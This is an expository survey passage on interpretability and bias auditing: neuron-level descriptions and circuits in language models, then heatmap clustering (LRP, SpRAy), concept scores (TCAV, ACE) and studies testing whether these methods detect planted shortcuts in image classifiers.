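All these descriptions start from the texts that activate a neuron, so they could still depend on the choice of texts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic avoid this by starting from what the neuron outputs. A neuron always adds the same list of numbers $w$, multiplied by its activation, whatever text activates it. This list is part of the model's weights, so it is the same for Wikipedia as for novels. Shone and Dunlap translated such lists into words with a lens, a tool similar to the one in the previous section.

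One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, is active in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the word "John" more likely. Judged only by what activates it, the neuron looks like another cat-and-car neuron, and an automated description of when it activates didn't mention John.

In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This removes another old objection, that each layer might use its own code.

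Shone and Dunlap name the BERT result among the reasons why researchers turned away from neurons. They answer, correctly, that a label for what a neuron adds can't change just because the model is run on different text. But they did not repeat the experiment, and BERT's output numbers have no $w$ of their own to read. Such a label also doesn't show when the neuron adds it. If a neuron in a bank's model makes the word "refuse" more likely, an auditor still has to run applications through the model to find out which applicants trigger it.

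Neurons chosen by both their triggers and their outputs are already of some practical use. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that they generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. (A later section covers their use in audits.)

### Circuits made of neurons

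A label for each neuron doesn't show how neurons work together. By November 2025, well before the dispute began, researchers at the AI research lab Transluce had traced circuits directly through neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which a model should continue with "have" and not "has". They ranked the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B by their effect on this choice, kept the top ones and set all others to their average activation. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb survived:

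$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

Here $m$ is the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one, averaged over the test sentences, and "nothing" means every neuron is set to its average. If $m$ is 6 for the full model, 1 with nothing and 5.5 with the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.9. Arora and colleagues also checked that the model's preference for the right verb disappeared when they switched off only the circuit. A circuit of about 200 neurons, out of nearly 460,000 in the model, passed both tests almost perfectly.

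According to Arora and colleagues, circuits made of sparse autoencoder features are no smaller than this, and they include error terms that neurons don't need. Earlier researchers got worse results from neurons partly because they measured what a whole layer adds to the running total. Using the activations inside the layer instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. This fits the idea that BERT's output numbers were the wrong place to look for single meanings.

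Arora and colleagues also returned to the question about the capital of the state containing a given city. They found small groups of neurons for the separate steps, such as going from the city to its state, and could change the model's answer by changing those neurons. As in Anthropic's study of Dallas, they could see the intermediate step in the model, but they didn't have to train a dictionary of millions of features first.

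### Larger models need more neurons

The 92.2% comes from a single model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extended the test to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Its authors allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each word fragment. In the Gemma 3 family from Google, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed still rose about twentyfold. Three other families followed the same trend:

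| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per word fragment |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These are all "dense" models, which have no experts and use all their neurons for every word fragment. Even the smallest share in Gemma 3 is far above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept, partly because their figure excludes the neurons of a "shared" expert, which processes every word fragment and which they left untouched. If we include those neurons, they kept about 18% of the neurons in use, although ranking all the neurons together would have lowered the necessary share to 12%.

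The router may also make neurons look more specialised than they are, because an expert receives only the word fragments that the router sends to it. When inneratom-ai sorted the same word fragments in two mixture-of-experts models with a simple clustering program instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. They have not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, whose router depends much less on which word fragment it is given.

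All of this is compatible with the claim that single neurons have functions that people can understand, which inneratom-ai plan to test separately, but it affects how the descriptions can be used. At ten words for each of 286,000 neurons, explaining how the largest Gemma 3 model predicts a single word fragment would take as much text as nearly thirty novels. The circuit for verbs is much easier to handle because its 200 neurons explain only a choice between two words, whereas the 286,000 have to preserve the model's predictions as a whole.

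testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another LessWrong post, raises the problem from the BERT experiment again. One reason to look inside models is to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations that nobody has tried, so results on familiar text are not enough. The post asks which texts Goodfire used and suggests several harder kinds: random gibberish, patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, strange word fragments that are known to confuse models, and prompts written to get around a model's safety training. An explanation should also tell us more about what the model will do than we could learn by simply reading the prompt.

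The agents can write texts that activate a neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion word fragments, which is some evidence that the descriptions hold outside that collection. But an agent bases these texts on the neuron's known function. If the neuron has another function that appears only in gibberish or in attacks on the model, the agent has no reason to look for it there.

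### From readable parts to a readable whole

Suppose every neuron in Qwen3-32B had a correct description. In 2023, Anthropic hoped that people could reason about an entire network if they knew its parts and how those parts interact.

Just reading the descriptions would take one person 27 years, at one minute per pole and 2,000 working hours a year. AI agents are much faster, and DeepTech reports that Goodfire's agents have examined up to 100,000 graphs of how neurons affect each other. But an agent would have to summarise its findings for people, and a short summary of three million descriptions will leave things out, just as a small decision tree does.

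There are far more interactions than neurons. Any two layers of Qwen3-32B have about 655 million pairs of neurons between them. Each layer can influence all later ones through the running total, so the whole model has about 1.3 trillion pairs. Most of these connections are probably too weak to matter, but which ones matter depends on the text, and the attention steps add more interactions. Cammarata expects progress to speed up, because each neuron researchers understand gives them clues about the neurons connected to it. That seems right for working out what the remaining neurons do, but it is less clear that it helps anyone see what all of them do together.

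The modular-addition network is the best example of a whole understood through its parts. Most of its neurons follow simple formulas, but someone with only a list of those formulas might never realise that the network adds numbers by rotating them around circles. The parts added up to an explanation because they all shared a principle. Recursive generalization describes how neurons acquire their roles, but it isn't a comparable principle for what a language model computes with them.

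The few percent of poles without an explanation may also be important. When DeepMind (2018) deleted neurons from image classifiers, the easily interpretable ones were no more important than the confusing ones. Those networks were much older, so we shouldn't expect exactly the same result today, but it is a reason to check what the unexplained neurons do before setting them aside.

Even if every neuron were explained, examining them one at a time could miss a bias. Shone and Dunlap found that a model usually gets a fact wrong only after researchers change many neurons, each representing something related to the fact. A bias may be spread across many neurons in the same way. For example, a bank's language model might score letters from loan applicants and have neurons for nursing, netball, maternity leave and hundreds of similar things, each of which lowers a letter's score by a quarter of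 a point when active. If the average letter from a woman activates 40 more of these neurons than the average letter from a man, women lose an average of ten points relative to men.

Every label in this example is correct, every effect is tiny, and no neuron has the label "woman". An auditor could read all the descriptions without noticing anything wrong. The ten-point difference appears only when somebody compares women's letters with men's, and the labels would then help to explain where it comes from.

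## Clustering heatmaps for one class: the horse photographs

An auditor who can't explain a whole model can still study how it recognises one class. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) did this for photographs of horses in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They found that one classifier often relied on a photographer's tag in the corner of the picture rather than on the horse.

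The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. In 1907, investigators found that Hans was reacting to the examiner's body language. Researchers now call a model a "Clever Hans" predictor if it gets the right answers from a spurious correlation.

### A tag in the corner

The photographs came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 pictures in 20 classes that researchers had long used to compare classifiers. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that computes statistics about small patches of a picture and adds them up with learned weights. On horses, the network scored 81.6% and the older model 80.5% in average precision, which measures how well a model ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one.

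Their heatmaps were much less alike. For the same photograph, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a small copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag because they came from the same online archive, and nobody who used the collection seems to have noticed in almost a decade.

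The researchers edited the pictures to check whether the tag mattered. When they cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier detected a horse. Removing the tag hardly changed the neural network's output.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also compared the horse pictures with and without tags across the test data, since two edited pictures don't prove a systematic bias. The Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones. The network did about equally well on both, so the tagged pictures probably weren't just easier.

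The usual accuracy test could not reveal any of this, because the test pictures came from the same collection and had the same tags. The classifier also used other shortcuts, such as recognising boats mainly by the water around them. A boat that hid the water counted as evidence against "boat". The classifier classified a shipwreck on land as "aeroplane".

### From a score back to the pixels

The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a model's score for a class among the pixels. It works backwards. The score is first divided among the neurons that produced it, in proportion to their contributions, and each neuron's portion is then divided among its own inputs, until the procedure reaches the pixels. In its basic form, the rule is

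$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$, and $z_{ij}$ is what neuron $i$ in the layer below contributed to its total, usually an activation multiplied by a weight. The fractions for each neuron add up to 1, so no relevance disappears on the way down. This is the conservation rule: the scores of all pixels add up to the model's output,

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

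For an invented example, take a network with two neurons and two inputs, a patch of the picture with the tag and a patch with the horse:

| | From the tag | From the horse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Neuron B | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The score for "horse" is neuron A's value plus half of neuron B's, which makes 10. A supplied 8 of these points and B supplied 2. Three quarters of A's total came from the tag, so 6 of its 8 points go to the tag and 2 to the horse. B's 2 points are split evenly between the tag and the horse. The tag ends up with 7 points and the horse with 3, which again add up to 10.

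When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the rule can give inputs far more relevance than the neuron itself has. If a neuron receives 5 from one input and −4.9 from another, its total is 0.1, and the two inputs get 50 times and −49 times the neuron's relevance. Researchers have therefore developed variants of the rule. LRP-ε adds a small number to the total to keep it away from zero, and LRP-αβ treats positive and negative contributions separately. The variants can produce different heatmaps for the same model and picture.

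### Sorting the heatmaps

A person can look through a few dozen heatmaps, but not reliably through thousands. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts them in five steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every picture of one class.
2. Shrink each heatmap to the same small size, here a grid of 20 by 20 numbers.
3. Build a graph that links each heatmap to the few others most similar to it.
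4. Use the graph to estimate how many clusters there are, and assign each heatmap to one.
5. Have a person look at examples from each cluster.

The fourth step uses a matrix called the graph Laplacian, $L = D - W$. $W_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between heatmaps $i$ and $j$, and the diagonal matrix $D$ contains the total strength of each heatmap's links. The number of zero eigenvalues of $L$ equals the number of groups of heatmaps that have no links to each other.

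Suppose there are four heatmaps, with a link of strength 1 between the first two and another between the last two. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, with one zero for each pair. Real groups are rarely so separate. Adding a weak link of strength 0.1 between the pairs changes the eigenvalues to about 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. Only one is now exactly zero, but the jump after the second still indicates two clusters. SpRAy looks for such jumps in a rescaled version of the matrix.

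For the Fisher vector classifier, the horse heatmaps revealed four strategies:

- a horse with its rider
- a tag in an upright picture
- hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding
- a tag in a wide picture

The two tag clusters probably reflect the same shortcut. SpRAy compares where the relevance is, and resizing puts the tags in tall and wide pictures in different places.

Each cluster is also a data slice that nobody had to define beforehand. Clustering the photographs themselves would not have produced these slices, because pictures with and without a tag otherwise look much alike. The neural network's heatmaps for horses formed a single cluster, which fits the finding that it didn't use the tag.

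### Blue strips around aeroplanes

The horse tag was a weak test of SpRAy, since the researchers already knew about it from looking at individual heatmaps. The aeroplane result is more impressive. Researchers had looked at the neural network's heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing anything wrong, but the eigenvalues for "aeroplane" had unusually large jumps. In one cluster, the relevance was concentrated along the top and bottom edges of the pictures.

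The cause was the padding around the photographs, which nobody had thought of as part of the data. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had filled the gaps around each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edge. This added plain blue strips above and below a wide photograph of a plane in flight, and the network had learned to treat such strips as evidence of an aeroplane.

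Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this by filling the gaps differently. Random noise lowered the average score for "aeroplane" most, a random plain colour lowered it less, and sky blue lowered it least. In photographs without aeroplanes, sky-blue strips raised the score, and strips at the top and bottom had more effect than strips at the sides. The network still recognised aeroplanes mainly by the aeroplanes themselves, so this bias was weaker than the one for horses, but it could cause false alarms in photographs of empty sky.

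### From 20 classes to a thousand

In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) applied SpRAy to ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Comparing the eigenvalues by hand would have taken too long, so they computed a score for how clearly each class's heatmaps separate into clusters and started with the highest-scoring classes.

The researchers found several likely shortcuts. Many pictures of cartons had Chinese characters across the middle, a group of mountain bike pictures had a grey border and a watermark, and many stoles were on mannequins, with the heatmaps highlighting the mannequins' heads. To check the score, the researchers looked through the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones. A high score was a very good sign of a shortcut, but a few of the lowest-scoring classes had one too.

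The researchers also tested the method on shortcuts they had planted. For each digit from 0 to 9, they coloured a fifth of the pictures of that digit and then trained a network on handwritten digits. SpRAy found most, but not all, of the shortcuts the networks had learned. The network trained with coloured 8s often mistook other coloured digits for 8s, yet its heatmaps did not form separate clusters.

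A cluster can also make a shortcut look more important than it is. The heatmaps for one cluster of garbage trucks strongly highlighted a watermark, but when Anders and colleagues added it to every test picture, the network's accuracy changed little. When they did the same with a jigsaw pattern from another class, the accuracy collapsed. Both had looked suspicious in the heatmaps, so the edited pictures were needed to tell which one mattered.

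### What kind of bias forms a cluster

The horse tag was an almost ideal target for SpRAy. It was visible in the pictures the researchers examined, it appeared in a fifth of the class and always near an edge, and anyone who saw it knew it wasn't part of a horse. Many biases lack at least one of these properties.

If the collection had contained no tagged pictures, no heatmap could have highlighted the tag, even if the classifier had learned to rely on it from other data. The same would happen if an auditor received a small sample that by chance included no tagged pictures. As with the BERT neurons, the result depends on which data the auditor uses.

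Unlike a tag, brightness, a colour cast or a person's age has no specific place in the picture. If a network judges faces, its heatmap may highlight the face whether the network uses the person's smile, age or sex. Anders and colleagues partly got around this by clustering the relevance of neurons inside the network instead of pixels. In the class "swimming trunks", this revealed a cluster of men's bare upper bodies. But people can't view relevance deep inside a network as a heatmap, so they have to work out from the photographs what a cluster has in common.

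A shortcut also has to be common enough to form a cluster. If only five of several hundred horse photographs had been tagged, their heatmaps would probably have been scattered among the others. Those heatmaps might still have looked strange, but a person would have found them only by chance.

Finally, SpRAy can separate a model's strategies, but somebody has to recognise which ones are wrong. The two most distinct clusters of swimming trunks were ordinary pictures of swimming trunks, and the upper bodies came third out of 32. The hurdles are harder to judge because the answer depends on what the model is for. A classifier that sorts a newspaper's sports photographs might reasonably use them, but one that looks for loose horses on a road should not.

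This also makes it hard to judge how well the method works for someone who doesn't know what to expect. The next section includes a blind test of explanation methods. A later section describes how researchers cluster attributions for tables of data, where there are no pictures.

### Objections to the heatmaps

All of this assumes that heatmaps show what a model uses. In 2024, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that widely used attribution methods, including SHAP, can be no better than guessing for answering some questions about a model, such as how its output would respond to a small change in one input.

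In the invented loan model, for example, Ana's two years in her job contribute 10 points to her score, and a third year would add another 5. Another model might also give 10 points for two years, but add nothing for a third or even subtract points. Ana's attribution would be 10 in all three cases, so she can't tell from it whether waiting another year would help. LRP has the same limitation, because its scores only divide up the output the model has already produced. The bank can answer Ana's question by running the model again with three years instead of two.

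Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, dispute the horse case more directly. They suspected that watermarks light up in heatmaps because they are bright and have sharp edges, whether or not a model has learned to use them. To test this, they trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark, which made it a useful clue. In the second, half of each had one, so it gave no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks.

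Only the networks trained on the first version depended on the watermark. Their AUROC, the probability of ranking a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture, was 0.92 on test pictures with the same pattern. It fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. The networks trained with a useless watermark scored 0.89 on both test sets.

The heatmaps hardly reflected this difference. Clark and colleagues tried five attribution methods, including two variants of LRP, and measured the importance of the watermarked area relative to the whole picture. When a watermark was present, the area had about twice the average importance per pixel in all three groups of networks. Its importance was highest in the networks that had never seen a watermark in training. The presence of a watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the area's importance,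 depending on the method, while whether the watermark had been a useful or a useless clue in training explained only 2% to 3%.

An edge-detection filter, which involves no trained model, produced similar pictures. The researchers also reversed the way the data encode brightness, so that darker pixels had higher values. This doesn't change the picture or what a network can learn from it, but LRP-ε then assigned the watermark less importance instead of more.

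An auditor with these heatmaps would have suspected all three groups of networks, though only one group had the bias. An auditor could also miss a bias, because a model may rely on something too inconspicuous to notice in a heatmap.

Some of the horse study's evidence doesn't depend on the heatmaps. The classifier's answer changed when the researchers cut out the tag or pasted it in, so the bias was real however they came to suspect it. Defenders of the study can also point out that the neural network's heatmap did not highlight the tag, even though it was just as conspicuous in that network's input. This argument is weaker, because Lapuschkin and colleagues used different variants of LRP for the two models.

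The aeroplanes are a better counterexample. Plain blue strips are about the least conspicuous thing in a photograph, yet they received high relevance. When the researchers replaced them with random noise, which is full of sharp contrasts, the evidence for "aeroplane" at the edges disappeared from the heatmaps. But this doesn't refute Clark and colleagues, because they ignored the sign of the scores and would also have counted strong evidence against a class as importance.

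Their experiments were also limited to one common type of neural network and the standard settings of each method, and did not test a Fisher vector classifier. They accept that what a model has learned still influences its heatmaps somewhat. Even so, a highlighted watermark is much weaker evidence than the horse case made it seem. As with the bank's postcodes, an auditor should edit the input and run the model again before reporting a bias.

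### Correcting a bias with few examples

Many methods for removing a shortcut from a model require labels showing which training pictures contain it, and SpRAy's clusters could provide these labels. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, April 2026) tested how well this works when data are scarce, as they often are in medicine.

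They used nine versions of five datasets, each with a known shortcut. For example, one task was to recognise smiling faces, in pictures where smiling people usually came with a bolder watermark, and another was to find cancer in tissue samples, where the colour of the picture depended on the hospital. Most versions had only 1,000 pictures. The rarest combinations, such as a smiling face with a faint watermark, had eight pictures for training and two for choosing between versions of the corrected model (validation).

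SpRAy produced usable labels for five of the nine versions. It worked well when the shortcut was the brightness of the background in simple artificial pictures. It failed when networks that recognised blond hair used the person's sex as a shortcut, and the clusters followed the colour of the background instead. In one version of the tissue task, the clusters followed a black bar that covered part of some pictures. The background colour and the black bar may also have been real shortcuts, but the researchers were trying to label different ones.

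Even the watermark on the faces was difficult, perhaps because every picture had one and only its strength varied. SpRAy put 30 pictures into one of the rare groups, but only six belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so after trying many settings, the researchers drew the boundaries by hand on two-dimensional maps of the heatmaps. They doubt that someone who didn't already know about the shortcut could have got the same results.

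They then compared five ways of correcting the networks. One, RR-ClArC, uses the labels to find the direction in the network's activations that corresponds to the shortcut, and retrains the network with a penalty for being sensitive to it. Another, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), doesn't need these labels. It alters each picture just enough to change the network's answer and asks a teacher whether the correct answer has changed too. If the alteration only made the watermark bolder and the person still isn't smiling, CFKD adds the altered picture to the training data with the label "not smiling".

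The table gives the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and shortcut, which counts rare combinations as much as common ones:

| Task | Uncorrected | RR-ClArC, true labels | RR-ClArC, SpRAy labels | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial squares | 51.1% | 79.6% | 86.8% | 94.5% |
| Smiling faces | 51.3% | 68.7% | 57.0% | 79.6% |
| Ovarian follicles | 72.5% | 79.8% | 68.8% | 83.9% |

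The first two rows cover the versions in which the shortcut was equally strong in both classes. CFKD did best in six of the nine versions but made no difference in one of the tissue tasks. Bender is one of its developers, and CFKD had considerable help in the comparison because its teacher was a network trained on data without the shortcut, which developers with a biased dataset usually don't have. A human expert in its place would have had to judge about 4,000 altered pictures for each dataset of 1,000.

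On the squares, RR-ClArC did better with SpRAy's labels than with the true labels, even though SpRAy's contained a few errors. Delzer and Bender attribute results like this mainly to the tiny validation sets. When a rare group has only two pictures, one lucky answer raises the group's accuracy by 50 percentage points, so developers can easily choose the wrong version of a corrected model.

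## Scoring concepts for a class, and a test with unknown biases

SpRAy sorts heatmaps into groups, but a person still has to work out what the pictures in a group have in common. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method that starts with a concept instead. A person names the concept, such as stripes, and a program measures whether it matters for a class, such as "zebra".

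### From example pictures to a score

The person first collects pictures of the concept, such as striped shirts and wallpaper for stripes. The pictures don't have to come from the model's training data, and the model doesn't need a label for the concept. Thirty pictures from a search engine were sometimes enough.

The program runs these pictures and a set of random ones through the network and records the activations at one layer. It then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The concept activation vector $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points to the side with the striped pictures.

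For each zebra picture $x$, the program then computes how the score for "zebra" would change if the activations moved a tiny step in this direction:

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of activations, $h$ is the calculation by which the rest of the network turns them into a score for "zebra", and the gradient $\nabla h$ lists how fast that score rises with each activation. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which the change is positive:

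$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of zebra pictures with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of zebra pictures}}$$

Suppose the layer has two neurons and the direction for stripes is (0.6, 0.8). For four invented zebra pictures, the calculation looks like this:

| Picture | Gradient | $S(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| 2 | (1, 0.5) | 1.0 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | 0.2 |
| 4 | (1, −1) | −0.2 |

Three of the four values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score depends only on the sign of each value, so the first picture adds no more to it than the third, although stripes affect the first picture ten times as much.

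Any set of pictures, even a meaningless one, produces some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a different random set for comparison each time. They keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its scores differ reliably from 0.5, the value they would expect from a concept unrelated to the class. In one layer, the concept "dots" got a high score for "zebra", but this test removed it.

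Kim and colleagues tried the method on two widely used image classifiers. Among the concepts that passed the check, stripes were consistently the most important texture for "zebra", and red was important for "fire engine". The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and the tests confirmed an earlier finding that linked ping-pong balls to one ethnic group. Neither classifier had a label for sex or ethnicity. These links would have been hard to show with a heatmap, which only marks places in a picture.

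However, the quality of the direction depends on the examples. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", pinstripes came first, probably because CEOs often wear pinstriped suits. Similarly, an auditor who tested the concept "female" using photographs of women in kitchens might measure the effect of kitchens instead.

To check TCAV scores against a known answer, the researchers trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written at the bottom. The word matched the picture more often in some training sets than in others. Testing the networks on pictures without words showed how much each depended on the word, and the TCAV scores matched this closely. The researchers also showed 50 people heatmaps from two of the networks and asked whether the picture or the word had mattered more. People answered correctly 52%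 of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right.

The main limit of TCAV for finding biases is that a person has to think of the concept first. Nobody would have tested the horse classifier for a copyright tag without first noticing the tag.

### Letting a program propose the concepts

In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues tried to remove this limit with a program called ACE. It takes about 50 pictures of a class and cuts each one into pieces at three scales, from 15 large pieces to 80 small ones. It then resizes every piece, runs it through the network and groups the pieces that produce similar activations in a late layer. Each group becomes a candidate concept and gets a TCAV score.

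The groups made sense to people. Thirty participants who had to pick the odd one out of six pieces were right 99% of the time, compared with 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. ACE also found concepts that nobody had asked about. For "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues looked through 50 of the training pictures and found a jersey in 48 of them.

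To check that the concepts mattered, they pasted pieces of each class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes they studied, the network classified more than 80% of these images correctly. So for some classes, a few textures are enough for the network to identify the class without a whole animal or object.

ACE can still miss a shortcut. It discards pieces that resemble too few others, which keeps the groups consistent but also removes anything that appears in only a few pictures. A concept also has to be a piece that the program can cut out, so it might be a tag but can't be overall brightness.

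A program can also propose too many concepts. One method draws a heatmap for each neuron, which makes about 8,000 for a single picture in a medium-sized network. Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, condensed these to ten per picture. They compared the ten with the marks ornithologists use to tell similar birds apart, drawn by hand on 300 photographs of five species. By this comparison, condensing the heatmaps reduced their quality only slightly. If a network relies on something outside these marks, it may have learned a shortcut, or a real difference the experts left out.

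### Planting a tag, stripes and a blur

Case studies like the one on basketballs report only what somebody found. To measure what explanations miss, researchers need models whose biases they know. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, made such models by planting the biases themselves. Such biases also occur in practice. Delzer and Bender mention a network that was supposed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on markers that differed between hospitals.

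Adebayo and colleagues used three tasks:

- estimating a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand (five classes, 12,282 training pictures)
- grading arthritis from an X-ray of the knee (five classes, 5,778 training pictures)
- recognising ten breeds of dog

For each biased network, they added one of three signals to the training pictures of a single class: a hospital's tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, they added the tag to the "pre-puberty" pictures.

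They then checked that each network had learned what they intended. They added the signal to pictures that the network had put in another class. If more than 85% of these pictures switched to the linked class, they counted the network as biased. A clean network had to stay below 10% for every signal and class.

The test covered three kinds of explanation: four types of heatmap, TCAV, and rankings of training pictures. The rankings order the pictures by their estimated influence on the network's error on a given test picture. If a network relies on the tag, the pictures ranked highest for a tagged hand should also have tags.

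For the heatmaps, they used a standard score of how alike two pictures look. Values between 0.2 and 0.4 mean weak similarity, and values above 0.75 mean strong similarity. They made three comparisons, and the table gives the range over the four types of heatmap for the hand X-rays:

| Measure | What it compares | A high value means | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal (K-SSD) | A biased network's heatmap for a picture with the signal, and an ideal heatmap that shows only the signal | The heatmap reveals the bias | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
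| Cause for concern (CCM) | Heatmaps from a biased and a clean network for a picture without the signal | The biased network looks normal | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm (FAM) | Heatmaps from a clean and a biased network for a picture with the signal | The clean network looks biased | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

People who suspected the tag could confirm it from the heatmap of a tagged picture. They could not confirm the blur from heatmaps, even when they suspected it and had a blurred picture to check.

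Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the second measure that heatmaps give no useful warning when the signal is unknown and absent from the pictures. The numbers alone don't quite show this, because for three of the four types, the values for the tag were between 0.35 and 0.39, so the biased network's heatmaps did look different from the clean network's. But an engineer usually has no clean network for comparison, and an unusual heatmap of an untagged hand doesn't show that a tag is the cause.

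False alarms were common. Heatmaps from clean networks often highlighted the tag too. In the dog pictures, they matched the tag nearly as well (0.73 to 0.81) as heatmaps from networks that relied on it (0.71 to 0.88). This agrees with what Clark and colleagues later found for watermarks.

TCAV raised fewer false alarms. When Adebayo and colleagues included the tag or the stripes among the concepts, the scores revealed the bias, but the scores did not reveal the blur even when the researchers tested for it. They also tested the parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, such as the wrist and finger joints. On these concepts alone, the scores of biased and clean networks did not differ significantly, so the scores can look normal even when a network relies on a tag.

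The rankings of training examples could even falsely reassure people. For a tagged picture, a biased network's top training examples included more tagged ones. Every tagged training picture belonged to the same class, so the share of top examples from the correct class also rose. Researchers treat a high share as a sign that a model has learned sensible similarities, so the biased network looked better than the clean one by this measure.

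### What 200 people concluded

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge classifiers of dog breeds. Participants saw the predictions with one kind of explanation or none, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for use. The researchers warned half of the conditions' participants about possible spurious signals and told the others nothing. These are the median ratings:

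| Explanation | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Biased model, no warning | Biased model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the group that received the warning and saw concept scores rejected the biased model. Without a warning, no explanation brought the median below 3.

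The explanations did have some use, however. Among people who weren't given a warning, those who saw heatmaps or concept scores rated the biased model one point lower than the clean one, while those who saw no explanations rated both the same. The explanations seem to have made people more hesitant about the biased model, but not enough to reject it. Ratings of around three would give a hospital little help in deciding whether to use a model.

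### Confirming a suspicion and searching without one

The same method can confirm a bias that an engineer already suspects but fail to reveal it to someone who doesn't. An engineer who suspects the tag can choose a tagged picture, ask for an explanation of the class linked to the tag, and look at the corner where the tag is. With TCAV, the engineer can add the tag to the list of concepts to test. Someone without that suspicion has to make all these choices by luck, and then recognise the tag as a problem among everything else the explanation highlights.

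False alarms also do more damage in a search. Suppose a test flags 90% of real shortcuts and 10% of harmless features. If an auditor thinks there is an even chance that a model uses the tag, a flag raises this to 90%. But if the auditor runs the test on 1,000 features, ten of which are real shortcuts, it flags nine of the shortcuts and 99 of the 990 harmless features. Only one flag in twelve is right, because most of the features tested are harmless.

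For the same reason, a very long list of concepts doesn't turn TCAV into a good search. *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty Aware* (2023) tested how irrelevant concepts on the list affect explanations. The researchers planted tags in pictures of cars and planes, then added animals to the list of concepts. As the list grew, two existing methods got steadily worse at ranking the relevant concepts, while the researchers' own method still ranked them highly with 50 irrelevant ones on the list. That is a real improvement, but the tags were on the list from the start, so the method didn't have to find a concept that was missing from it.

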